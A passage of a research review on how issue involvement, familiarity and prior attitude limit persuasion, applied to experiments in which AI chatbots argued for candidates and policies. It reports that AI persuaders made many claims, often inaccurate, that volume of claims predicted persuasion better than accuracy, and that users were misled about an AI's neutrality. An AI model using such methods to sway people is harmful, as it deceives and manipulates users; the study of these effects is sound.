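| | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

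Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments produced about 1.1 units more support than weak ones on average, while the expert source produced only 0.1 more than the school class. Among the other students, argument quality made a difference of 0.3 and the source a difference of 0.7. Personal relevance raised support by about 0.5 when the arguments were strong and lowered it by about 0.3 when they were weak.

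A control group of 18 students who heard no speech averaged −0.18. Only two groups were significantly more favourable than the control group, and both had heard strong arguments for an exam next year. Students who heard weak arguments from the school class scored below the control group, but not by enough to show that the speech backfired.

How much students remembered didn't explain the result. They recalled more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones (4.2 versus 3.2), but among students given the same version, those who recalled more didn't agree more with the speaker. This fits the idea that people's own thoughts about a message persuade them more than the content they remember.

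In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern outside the university, using magazine advertisements for a disposable razor. Argument quality had more effect on people who were involved with the product, and the presence of sports celebrities had more effect on people who weren't.

### How reliable is the outcome effect?

One criticism is that the finding is true by definition, because the researchers chose their strong arguments by testing which ones made students think favourable thoughts. *Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) compares discovering that such arguments persuade better to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. The criticism is fair for the average advantage of strong arguments. It doesn't explain why that advantage was three times as large when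 the exam was due next year, which is the result the model depends on. But because the model defines strength by people's reactions, a strong argument in these experiments needn't be sound.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, also challenge the distinction between the two routes. They argue that a statistic and an expert's endorsement are both evidence, which people handle in the same way. The exam experiment gives this view some support, since the arguments also affected how students saw the source. On an 11-point scale, students rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, while the Carnegie label made a difference of only about one point. A chatbot that produces detailed arguments may likewise come to seem like an expert, even to a user who had no prior opinion of its competence.

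The most serious problem is that the outcome effect depends on who ran the experiment. Johnson and Eagly compared studies by Petty, Cacioppo and others with ties to Ohio State University against studies by other teams. In the Ohio State studies, outcome-relevant involvement raised persuasion by 0.56 SD with strong arguments and lowered it by 0.58 SD with weak ones. The other teams found effects of +0.14 with strong arguments and +0.01 with weak ones, neither clearly different from zero. Johnson and Eagly checked whether the Ohio State researchers had used better strong arguments and worse weak ones, but independent ratings showed no such difference. They suggest that the Ohio State team may have made the issues feel more pressing, or may have left weaker results unpublished. Until someone settles this, +0.14 is a more cautious estimate for strong arguments than the overall +0.31.

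Prior knowledge seems to limit the effect too. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Eagly, describes two experiments on this. In the first, outcome-relevant involvement made people more sensitive to argument quality only if they said they knew little about the topic. People who know a lot may also differ in other ways, so the second experiment varied how much participants knew, and the result was the same. Prior knowledge could also explain an odd case in the 1989 review, in which strong arguments for essay exams over multiple-choice exams worked less well on students whom the change would affect. Students have years of experience with exams, so a stranger's arguments may have little influence on them.

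If so, the outcome effect may reflect how people form attitudes more than how they change them. Most students had probably never thought about comprehensive exams before a researcher asked for their opinion.

### One kind of involvement or several?

Petty and Cacioppo replied to the review in 1990, arguing that one kind of involvement is enough to explain the findings, because caring about an issue makes people think harder whatever their reason for caring. On issues tied to their values, they argued, people also tend to have firm attitudes and supporting knowledge that bias their thinking, so more thought produces more counterarguments. Johnson and Eagly answered that the findings require separate types of involvement. They argued that concern for one's values isn't just a very intense concern for outcomes, since it reduces persuasion even when the arguments are strong.

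The meta-analysis gives each side some support. People with value-relevant involvement are persuaded less than less involved people, by 0.58 SD when the arguments are weak but only 0.28 SD when they are strong. Argument quality therefore matters more to them, by 0.30 SD, which it wouldn't if they had simply stopped listening. The corresponding figure for outcome-relevant involvement is 0.57 SD, but the strong and weak arguments in those studies also differed more in quality, by 2.5 points on the students' 15-point scale compared with 1.2 in the value studies. Relative to that difference, both types of involvement make people more sensitive to quality by about the same amount. This is a rough comparison across different experiments, but it fits Petty and Cacioppo's claim that caring about an issue makes people think harder, whatever their reason for caring.

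It doesn't explain why people whose values are at stake are also persuaded less overall. Petty and Cacioppo attribute this to knowledge and existing attitudes, while Johnson and Eagly attribute it to people's desire to defend their values. The studies can't separate these explanations, because value-laden issues are usually familiar. In nine of the fifteen value studies, participants already knew a lot about the issue, and in three more, the issues participants cared about differed in familiarity from the issues they didn't care about. In fifteen of the twenty outcome studies, by contrast, participants knew little or nothing about the issue.

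Cho and Boster found that people with strong value-relevant involvement also tend to hold more extreme attitudes, so the distance between their views and the message could explain their resistance, as in the prohibition study. Outcome-relevant involvement also went with extremity in their survey, so the problem isn't limited to values. Johnson and Eagly reply that researchers varied value-relevant involvement in so many ways that no single confound is likely to explain all the results. This only partly answers the objection, because people who score high will probably be both better informed and more extreme, whether researchers sort them by importance ratings or by latitudes.

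A better test would use an issue that few people know about, such as who should own the data from household water meters. Researchers would randomly assign participants to be told either that the issue is about privacy and freedom or that it will change their water bill. Everyone would hear the same strong arguments. If the privacy group changed their views less, the resistance would have to come from the link to values, since neither group would have much knowledge or a firm attitude to defend.

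### What should happen when an AI supplies the arguments?

The AI persuaders in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues made far more claims per conversation than the eight arguments in the exam speech. Suppose that an AI's claims seem strong to most people, that it moves people who don't care about an issue by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that the standard deviation is 20. The meta-analytic averages for strong arguments then give these predictions:

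- For people who care about the outcome, 10 + 0.31 × 20 ≈ 16 points, or about 13 with the more cautious estimate of 0.14.
- For people who care because of their values, 10 − 0.28 × 20 ≈ 4 points.

AI may well have the larger effect on a choice between two pension funds. The choice matters a great deal to the saver, who probably knows little about fund charges and has no moral commitment to either fund. The same could be true of a local levy for flood defences, if residents mainly want to know what it will cost and whether it will protect their homes. AI should be much less persuasive on abortion, though it may still have some effect. These calculations extrapolate from short messages, which averaged about 560 words and were aimed almost entirely at students, so the order of the effects is more informative than their size. Experiments with AI on moral and identity-linked views test this more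 directly.

Adding arguments should help most with people who don't care about the issue. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite an experiment in which people who weren't examining a message closely agreed more when it contained nine arguments instead of three. Adding weak arguments could backfire with people who care about the outcome. Johnson and Eagly suggest that nine weak arguments made a message more convincing to uninvolved readers and less convincing to involved ones, who noticed that the arguments were poor. A saver comparing pensions, for example, may trust an AI more if it gives three good reasons than if it adds six bad ones to them.

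There is little evidence that longer messages overcome value-based resistance. After controlling for argument strength, Johnson and Eagly found that each additional 500 words widened the gap in persuasion between people with high and low value-relevant involvement by about 0.25 SD. The longer messages may have been more persuasive to uninvolved people without making involved people more resistant. The estimate also rests on only fifteen results, and it would be unwise to extend it to a conversation of several thousand words.

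You can't always tell from the topic why people care about it. One study in the 1989 review was about higher tuition fees at the University of California. Johnson and Eagly classified it under values rather than outcomes because students had marched on the State Capitol, and the governor, the press and the university's regents were debating the issue. Involved students in the study were especially hard to persuade. A flood levy could also shift from a question of outcomes to one of values if it became a fight about whether the city council can be trusted with money.

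Many issues involve both people's values and outcomes that affect them. Averaging the answers that Cho and Boster report for abortion gives 4.6 out of 7 for value-relevant involvement and 4.8 for outcome-relevant involvement, perhaps because two thirds of the students were women. Johnson and Eagly suspect that the motive to defend one's values has the stronger effect in such cases, so the prediction is still that people will resist persuasion on abortion. Researchers who want to test this with an AI should measure both types of involvement before the conversation starts. If they ask only how important the issue is, they will group people who should be easier to persuade with people who should be harder to persuade, and may wrongly conclude that caring makes no difference.

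Caring about the outcome also gives people only limited protection against manipulation, because they can examine an argument closely without being able to check its facts. The students in the exam experiment paid close attention to the arguments but couldn't check whether exams had really raised test scores elsewhere. Similarly, a saver who doesn't know what funds normally charge will probably notice if an AI gives her an irrelevant anecdote, but an invented figure for the average charge could persuade her as well as a true one, and her close attention may even increase its effect.

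## Does AI change views on unfamiliar issues more than on settled ones?

Social judgment theory and research on involvement both suggest that AI should change opinions most on issues people have barely thought about. One way to test this is to have AI argue about a famous issue and an obscure one and compare the effects. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the two issues will differ in much more than how well people know them.

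### Three elections and a ballot measure

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments that allow this kind of comparison. In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their presidential preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to their vote, such as immigration or trustworthiness, and explained why. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants respectively, all of whom discussed a policy issue.

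Another experiment concerned a November 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. The researchers explained the measure to 501 people and asked them to rate it from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes). Those who gave a rating between 20 and 80 then talked to an AI that argued for either a yes or a no vote.

The table compares people who talked to one AI with people who talked to the opposing AI. If one AI raises ratings by 5 points and the other lowers them by 5, the gap is 10. The figures are therefore roughly twice what a comparison with a neutral control group would give.

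| Vote | Participants | Gap between the opposing AIs (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election | 766 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish president | 523 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Massachusetts psychedelics measure (people starting between 20 and 80) | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

(The Canadian and Polish rows cover only participants whose AI had the standard instructions.)

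Stated voting intentions followed the same order across the elections. The share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking to the pro-Harris AI than after talking to the pro-Trump one. In Canada the equivalent differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. Even the American effect isn't trivial. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. (Both of them also reviewed the paper by Lin and colleagues for the journal.)

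AI moved opinion on a state ballot measure about eight times as much as it moved preferences between two of the world's most famous people. The theories predict this pattern. But the researchers didn't measure how familiar people were with the ballot measure or how many positions on it they would accept, so the result doesn't show that familiarity or involvement produced the difference.

The Massachusetts experiment also shows that the change was narrow. After the conversation, participants rated several related policies. Among those who started between 20 and 80, the gap between the two AIs was 16.1 points for legalising psychedelics in general, 8.9 for legalising drugs, 5.3 for legalising synthetic drugs, and 2.6 for legalising cannabis. The cannabis gap could be chance. It may have been small because the AI had argued about psychedelics and its arguments didn't seem relevant to other drugs,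 so it isn't clear evidence that people had already made up their minds about cannabis.

### Why did the American election move people so little?

In their replies to reviewers, published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues suggest that additional facts made less difference because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. They describe this as one possible explanation that needs further work.

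If AI persuades largely by giving people information, it should persuade less when they already have the information. Results from Canada and Poland support this explanation. When researchers told some of the AIs to persuade without facts or evidence, the gap between the opposing AIs fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. However, the instructions in Canada also banned rational argument, counterevidence and critical thinking, which one reviewer called "extremely lobotomizing". The drop there may therefore come from losing arguments in general rather than facts in particular.

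American preferences were also more stable. A statistical model based mainly on people's initial ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in final ratings in the United States, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. Part of the difference arises because Americans' initial ratings were more spread out, which makes final ratings easier to predict.

Familiarity and involvement are different, since a voter can have heard every argument about Trump and still be uninterested. If familiarity explains the small American effect, AI should also have little effect on issues that people know well but don't care about. If involvement explains it, AI should change views on those issues easily. The four votes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and there are several others.

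Many Americans started at 0 or 100. Someone at 0 can't move any further towards Harris, so the gap between the two AIs' effects on that person comes only from the pro-Trump AI. Both AIs can move someone at 50, so the gap combines their effects. A completely polarised electorate would therefore show about half the gap of an undecided one, even if the AIs were equally persuasive in both.

This matters, but it can't explain the whole difference. Half of the 22.7-point gap in Massachusetts is still about 11 points, nearly four times the American figure. A more direct check is to look at people who began with extreme ratings of the psychedelics measure. They talked either to an AI that argued against their view or to a control AI. The opposing AI moved strong opponents by 14.8 points and strong supporters by 5.6. Even the smaller effect is about twice the gap in the presidential experiment, where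 people at the extremes also had room to move in only one direction.

A voter's preference between two presidential candidates combines her opinions on the economy, abortion, immigration, character and many other subjects, but each conversation began with only one of these. Suppose her preference rests on ten considerations of equal weight. If an AI changes her view of one of them by 20 points, her overall preference changes by 2 points. If her opinion of the psychedelics measure rests on three equally weighted considerations, the same 20-point change moves that opinion by almost 7 points.

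People could therefore be just as persuadable on each particular question about Trump as they are about psychedelics, and their overall preference would still move less. This is a serious problem for any comparison between candidates and policies, but it doesn't explain why Canadian and Polish voters moved more than American ones, since all three groups rated candidates.

American voters may resist arguments about a candidate because changing their minds feels like betraying their party, while a ballot measure on psychedelics involves party loyalty less. Feelings about the parties were hard to shift. After the conversations, people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI and those who had talked to the pro-Trump AI differed by no more than 0.3 points out of 100 in how they felt about either party. But Canadian and Polish elections are partisan too, so partisanship explains the difference between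 countries only if it is unusually strong in America or if a two-party contest makes people more resistant. One of the reviewers raised this possibility, but the experiments don't test it.

Some positions are easier to argue for than others. In the American experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to discuss policy or personality. Their regression results imply a gap between the two AIs of about 3.8 points for conversations about policy and 1.9 for conversations about personality. The candidates were equally famous in both cases, so familiarity with them can't explain the difference. Perhaps an AI can produce more useful evidence about a tax plan than about a candidate's humility.

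This also makes the comparison between countries a little fairer. Canadian and Polish participants discussed only policy, so the best American figure to compare with theirs is 3.8 points, not 2.9. The Canadian effect is then 2.6 times the American one instead of 3.5 times.

The experiments also didn't all use the same AI systems, but this probably matters less, because models from three developers were about equally persuasive in the Canadian experiment.

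I can only speculate about how to rank these explanations, but a lack of room on the scale can't account for most of the difference between the presidential race and the ballot measure. Prior information could account for much of it, but so could the breadth of the candidate rating.

In the American experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental, and revealed only afterwards that they had instructed it to support a candidate. This matters for manipulation risk because a false belief in the AI's neutrality may have contributed to the effect. The study didn't compare informed and uninformed participants.

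### When people choose the topic

The effects in Canada and Poland also varied with the policy issue under discussion. Comparing issues within a country keeps the candidates the same, which comparing countries does not, but participants picked the issue themselves. People who choose abortion as their top concern probably differ in religion, age and party from people who choose taxation, and any of these differences could change how they respond to an AI.

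Everyone also discussed the issue they considered most important, so the study can't compare these conversations with ones about issues that participants didn't care about. Lin and colleagues told reviewers that assigning specific topics might have produced larger effects, and they left random assignment for future research. They label their comparison between issues as exploratory, meaning they hadn't planned it before seeing the data.

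### When researchers assign the topic

*DeliberationBench* avoids self-selection by randomly assigning 4,088 Americans to one of twelve topics and one of six AI models. Six topics concerned US politics, including taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules. The other six concerned how chatbots should behave, for example whether they should seem human or cite local news sources. Few people are likely to have had firm opinions on the chatbot questions, and the parties had no well-known positions on most of them.

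The models had no instruction to persuade, and participants treated them as discussion partners, so the study measures how opinions change when someone talks an issue over with an ordinary assistant. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, or 9.4 and 13.0 points on the 100-point scale used elsewhere.

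The larger change on the less familiar questions fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence. These averages count movement in either direction and don't subtract the change in the control group. Suppose someone has no opinion about whether chatbots should cite local newspapers. She might answer 4 before the conversation and 6 afterwards because she is guessing both times, and that would count as a change of 2. Since people answer less consistently when they have no settled view, the average would be higher on unfamiliar questions even if the AI had no influence.

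The same study found almost no difference between the two sets of topics on other measures. When asked whether the conversation had changed their views, 44.0% of those who discussed politics said yes, as did 43.8% of those who discussed chatbots. Opinions also spread out by about the same amount, with the standard deviation rising by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions.

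The choice of AI model mattered little for any topic. Models differed significantly in their influence on only one of the twelve, targets for cutting emissions, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The peculiarities of a particular chatbot therefore don't seem to explain why views on some topics are easier to influence than views on others.

The topics may also provoke resistance that is too similar to give the theory a fair test. The researchers needed questions from earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss policies with one another and with experts. They left out immigration and other issues on which those polls had become outdated. Raising the tax rate on very high incomes is controversial in the United States, but it may not provoke the kind of resistance that immigration does. The unfamiliar topics raise another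 problem, because participants were discussing chatbots with a chatbot. Someone who enjoys the conversation may become more favourable to humanlike chatbots without considering any arguments about them. The control group also talked to a chatbot, and its opinions didn't shift in the direction of the earlier polls. This suggests that mere contact with a chatbot doesn't explain the study's main results, though it could still have affected answers to individual questions.

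### What the 2025 meta-analysis says about topic

Hölbling and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders across twelve results from seven studies. On average, the two were about equally persuasive, differing by only 0.02 SD. But results varied widely, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The subject of the message is an obvious possible explanation for those differences.

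The topic alone explained little. AI's performance relative to humans was 0.04 SD lower in politics than in health, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers also controlled for the AI model and for whether people had a conversation or read a single message, the gap grew to 0.22 SD and became statistically significant.

The larger figure deserves little weight. The analysis estimates six quantities from only twelve results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may reflect chance patterns in the data. Also, all four health results come from single written messages, while four of the six political results come from conversations. Separating the effect of the subject from the effect of the format therefore requires assuming how well AI would do in a conversation about health.

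More fundamentally, the meta-analysis can detect whether AI's advantage over human writers varies by topic, but not whether views on some topics are easier to change. Suppose an AI and a human writer each move people by 10 points on a local flood levy and by 2 points on abortion. The difference between AI and human is zero on both issues, so the meta-analysis would find that the topic makes no difference, even though views on the levy moved five times as far.

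Broad labels such as "politics" also put debates about an obscure regulation and a bitterly contested law in the same category. The meta-analysis includes two results from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), each based on 300 participants. That study grouped its debate topics by how strongly people hold opinions on them, but the meta-analysis labels both results simply as politics. Grouping topics by strength of opinion is more informative than grouping them by subject. However, topics that provoke strong opinions also tend to be better known and more partisan, so a difference between the groups would not show which of these features caused it.

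### What would a clean test look like?

One way to test this is to vary people's familiarity with a single issue. Suppose researchers choose a question that few people have considered, such as whether a coastal region should license private seaweed farms. Half of the participants read a balanced briefing on it, and the other half read about something unrelated. A week later, everyone talks either to an AI that argues for licensing or to one that discusses a neutral topic. The policy, the rating scale and the AI's instructions are the same for both halves, and random assignment makes the halves similar in politics and personality. If the AI has less effect on people who read the briefing, familiarity reduces persuasion.

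The researchers could vary involvement separately, much as in the exam experiment, by telling some participants that the farms would be off their own coast and others that the farms would be in a distant region. This would show whether caring about the outcome matters when knowledge is held constant.

Even with this design, the briefing might protect people either because they have already heard the AI's facts or because it led them to form an opinion they now want to keep. To test which explanation is right, another group could read a briefing with facts the AI won't use. If these people also resist, having an opinion matters. If they don't, the AI was probably less persuasive after the first briefing because it had nothing new to tell them.

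The briefing will also change some people's ratings, so the researchers should measure opinions again just before the conversation and compare people who start from the same position. Otherwise they might conclude that people resisted persuasion when their ratings were already near the end of the scale and had little room to move.

Neither Lin and colleagues nor *DeliberationBench* varied familiarity in this way. One of the dissertation experiments on topic knowledge came closer by changing how much participants knew about an issue, but none of them used an AI persuader.

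The alternative is to compare a very large number of issues. Researchers would first measure how familiar, important and partisan each issue is, what people already think about it, and how strong independent judges find the arguments on each side. They would then randomly assign each participant to an issue and check whether views change less on familiar issues than on unfamiliar ones that match them on the other measures. Twelve topics are too few for this, especially when they fall into two blocks that differ in several ways. The 707 issues that Hackenburg and colleagues used in Britain would be a much better starting point, if enough of them are familiar without being partisan, or important to people without being familiar. If nearly every familiar issue is also partisan, adding participants won't separate the effect of familiarity from that of partisanship.

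## Are people who disagree strongly moved less?

Issues differ in many ways, so it is easier to compare people's responses on a single issue. An AI argues for one policy, and researchers check whether opponents of the policy move as far as everyone else. Social judgment theory predicts that persuasion shrinks once the policy is far enough from a person's own position, so strong opponents should move less than mild ones. In the largest experiments, opponents moved further than average, but the main results group strong and mild opponents together, so they don't show whether strong opponents moved less.

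### How far do opponents move?

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which involved 42,357 people, a conversation with an AI moved participants an average of 9.4 points towards the AI's position. Those who initially disagreed with that position moved more, by an average of 15.2 points. If about half of the participants initially disagreed, the rest moved by an average of only 3.6 points.

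This looks like the linear rule, the rival to social judgment theory. Under the linear rule, people always move the same fraction of the distance between their own position and the one being argued for. Suppose opponents started at 25 on average and everyone else at 75. If both groups moved a fifth of the way to 100, opponents would gain 15 points and the others 5. These starting positions are invented, so the match shows only that the linear rule could produce results of this size.

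Social judgment theory could still be right about strong opponents, because "initially disagreed" covers both someone at 45 and someone at 2. If half of the opponents started near 40 and gained 25 points, while the other half started near 5 and gained 5, the average gain would still be 15.

In the Massachusetts experiment by Lin and colleagues, strong opponents of the psychedelics measure moved at least as far as people nearer the middle, if the two opposing AIs were equally effective. Strong supporters, however, moved much less when an AI argued against the measure. Both groups started far from the position they heard, so distance alone can't explain the difference. Also, few voters are likely to have thought much about psychedelics policy, so extreme ratings may not reflect strong attitudes.

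### Ceilings and regression to the mean

Part of the difference between opponents and supporters comes from the scale, because people who start near 100 have little room to rise. If a conversation would otherwise raise everyone's rating by 15 points, opponents will move further on average than supporters, even though it is equally persuasive to both.

Limited room to rise seems unlikely to explain the whole 2025 result. To reduce a 15-point gain to 3.6 points, most of the non-opponents would have had to start within a few points of 100. Hackenburg and colleagues chose only ten of their 707 policy stances for moderate public support, so many people may have started near the top on the others, but probably not most. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by comparing strong opponents with people near the middle of the scale, since both have room to rise.

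Another artefact, regression to the mean, can make strong opponents look persuaded when their views haven't changed. Suppose 200 people all have a settled view of 30, but their answers vary, and on any day half answer 20 and half answer 40. A researcher labels the 100 people who answer 20 as strong opponents and asks them again a week later. This time half answer 20 and half answer 40, so their average rises by 10 points without any persuasion. The people who first answered 40 fall by 10 points on average, which looks like backfire.

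A control group corrects for regression to the mean, as long as the researcher selects its members in the same way. If the supposed strong opponents rise from 20 to 34 after talking to an AI, and from 20 to 30 after talking about the weather, the AI's effect is 4 points, not 14. The 15.2-point result is also a difference from a control group, so regression to the mean is not a good explanation for it.

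### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their 2026 study to compare AI with human persuaders, but it also includes results for people who disagreed with the stance they discussed, and these are easy to misread. In three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy stances. The fourth concerned charitable donations, which AI also raised more effectively than professional canvassers did. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

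The human persuaders were given a good chance of winning. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten stances they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. Most later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their own past conversations. Another group consisted of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. All the persuaders except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

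| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's effect was 13.9 points across the first two experiments, though most of it had faded when the researchers contacted participants again months later. The best individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. The figures come from several statistical models, so a human's effect and AI's lead over that human don't always add up to 13.9.

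After talking to an AI, 48% of initial opponents supported the policy, 16.5 percentage points more than after talking to a human persuader (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 20.1). Regression to the mean can't explain this gap, because it affects both groups. But the share of people who change sides depends heavily on where they start. If opponents were spread evenly between 0 and 50 and each gained 14 points, 28% would cross the midpoint. If they all started above 36, the same gain would move all of them across. The 48% figure therefore doesn't show that AI won over people who strongly disagreed.

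The researchers also tested whether AI's lead over humans depended on 14 characteristics of the participants, and initial attitude mattered most clearly. AI led by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial support (only a quarter of participants were less favourable) and by 3.7 points among people at the 75th. It is tempting to conclude that AI moves opponents further than supporters, but these figures describe its lead, not its total effect. Here are two sets of invented results that would produce exactly the same leads:

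| | AI's effect | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If AI moves opponents more** | | | |
| Less favourable participants | 16.0 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| More favourable participants | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| **If AI moves opponents less** | | | |
| Less favourable participants | 10.0 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| More favourable participants | 12.0 | 8.3 | 3.7 |

In the lower half of the table, AI does worse with opponents than with supporters, but its lead over humans is larger with opponents because humans do so badly with them. The ceiling also narrows the gap between AI and humans among people who already agree. The same caution applies to knowledge of the issue, the only other characteristic that clearly mattered. AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more, but these figures don't show how far either group moved in total.

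### Do all groups move in parallel?

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Coppock (2021) argues that opposing groups respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount. For instance, supporters and opponents of immigration would both become slightly more favourable after reading an argument for it, and would remain about as far apart as before. The strong form of this claim is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, and the weak form is that no group moves the opposite way. Coppock concedes that the strong form is easy to refute, but says that the effects rarely differ enough between groups to matter politically.

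In one of his examples, Americans read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favour of a flat income tax. On a scale from 1 to 7, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans (about 19 on a 100-point scale) and 0.54 among Democrats (about 9), compared with people who read no article. In a separate sample of policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats, although the parties started about 2.5 points apart.

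Both parties moved towards the article's position, but "parallel" overstates how similar their movement was. Republicans in the first sample moved twice as far as Democrats, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The difference among the professionals could easily have been due to chance. Coppock describes the differences as mild, which may be fair when asking whether argument is futile, but a twofold difference is considerable for someone deciding whom to target with a limited budget.

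In the flat tax experiment, the group that was already more favourable moved further, whereas in the 2025 AI result, the AI moved opponents further than average. Both results fit the weak form of the claim, at least on average, but neither fits the strong form.

A more basic objection is that party averages can hide the differences that social judgment theory predicts. Suppose half of the members of each party care deeply about tax and don't move, while the other half care little and move by 10 points. Both parties then move by 5 points on average, even though commitment determines who can be persuaded. To test the theory, researchers need to divide people by how strongly they disagree, not by party, age or education.

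Coppock also limits his claim to facts and arguments. He excludes messages about which groups support a policy, because these can move parties in opposite directions. The distinction is reasonable but hard to maintain in practice. Even the flat tax article identified its author as a Republican. A chatbot could easily make an argument about costs and also tell the user that most people in their party agree, and Coppock's claim covers only the argument.

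People may also move by different amounts because they know different amounts about an issue. The political scientist David Broockman told The Ringer that people are easier to persuade about things they know less about. If so, whichever side of a policy debate knows less about the policy should move further. This is compatible with Coppock's findings when both sides are equally well informed, but on many issues they won't be.

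### Why does personalisation add so little?

If opponents and supporters need different arguments, an AI should persuade better when it knows who it is talking to. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, say that personalised messages from language models are often more effective than general ones. In their experiment, people who read a personalised reply from a bot moved further towards the truth about political statements than people who read only other participants' replies. But no group read a bot's reply without personalisation, so the experiment can't confirm that personalisation made the difference.

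In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised with general persuasion in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that came with details such as age, ideology and party. In the third version, a separate model used the same kind of information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added more than 1 point.

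They interpret this as support for theories, including Coppock's, in which people respond to messages in similar ways. That inference holds for which argument works best on whom, but it doesn't show that opponents and supporters move equally far. Suppose evidence about costs moves opponents by 12 points and supporters by 4, while evidence about fairness moves them by 9 and 3. Opponents move three times as far, yet costs are the better argument for both groups. Knowing each person's position wouldn't make an AI more persuasive, because it would use the costs argument for everyone.

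The small gain from personalisation may also understate how much adapting to the listener helps. A model with no information about a participant could still read her replies and answer her objections, so the general version was partly personalised too. In one comparison, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points further. Some of that extra effect may come from answering objections, though a conversation also has room for more arguments.

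The 0.43 points don't count against the prediction, because these experiments didn't test the personalisation that social judgment theory recommends, in which the AI changes the position it argues for. The researchers assigned a stance to each conversation and measured agreement with that stance, whatever the participant's starting point. A model told that someone had started at 10 could begin with a modest version of the proposal, but its instructions didn't require it to.

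### Do more claims win over opponents?

Training and instructions affected persuasiveness more than personalisation did. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, apparently only because of their post-training, the stage where developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to score at least 12 possible replies at each turn, so the system could send the one most likely to persuade. This added 2.3 points to the open models' 7.3-point effect, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models.

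Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values and listening to their views before arguing both did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, although both methods should suit people who disagree. When the researchers combined the settings they predicted would be most persuasive, the effect rose to 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

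The researchers think that claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, explains much of this. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 study, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of conversations.

A large number of claims could be especially useful for persuading opponents, because they object for different reasons and the AI can't identify in advance which one matters to a given person. For example, a resident might oppose a congestion charge mainly because of its effect on disabled drivers. If each claim has a 5% chance of addressing that concern, 12 claims have a 46% chance of addressing it at least once, and 37 claims have an 85% chance. Many claims might also persuade her by making the case seem strong, or by arriving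 too fast for her to think of counterarguments. The published estimates don't show whether additional claims move opponents more than supporters, so this remains a hypothesis.

The claims needn't be accurate for the link to hold. In the 2026 study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Asking a model for more facts can also lower its accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

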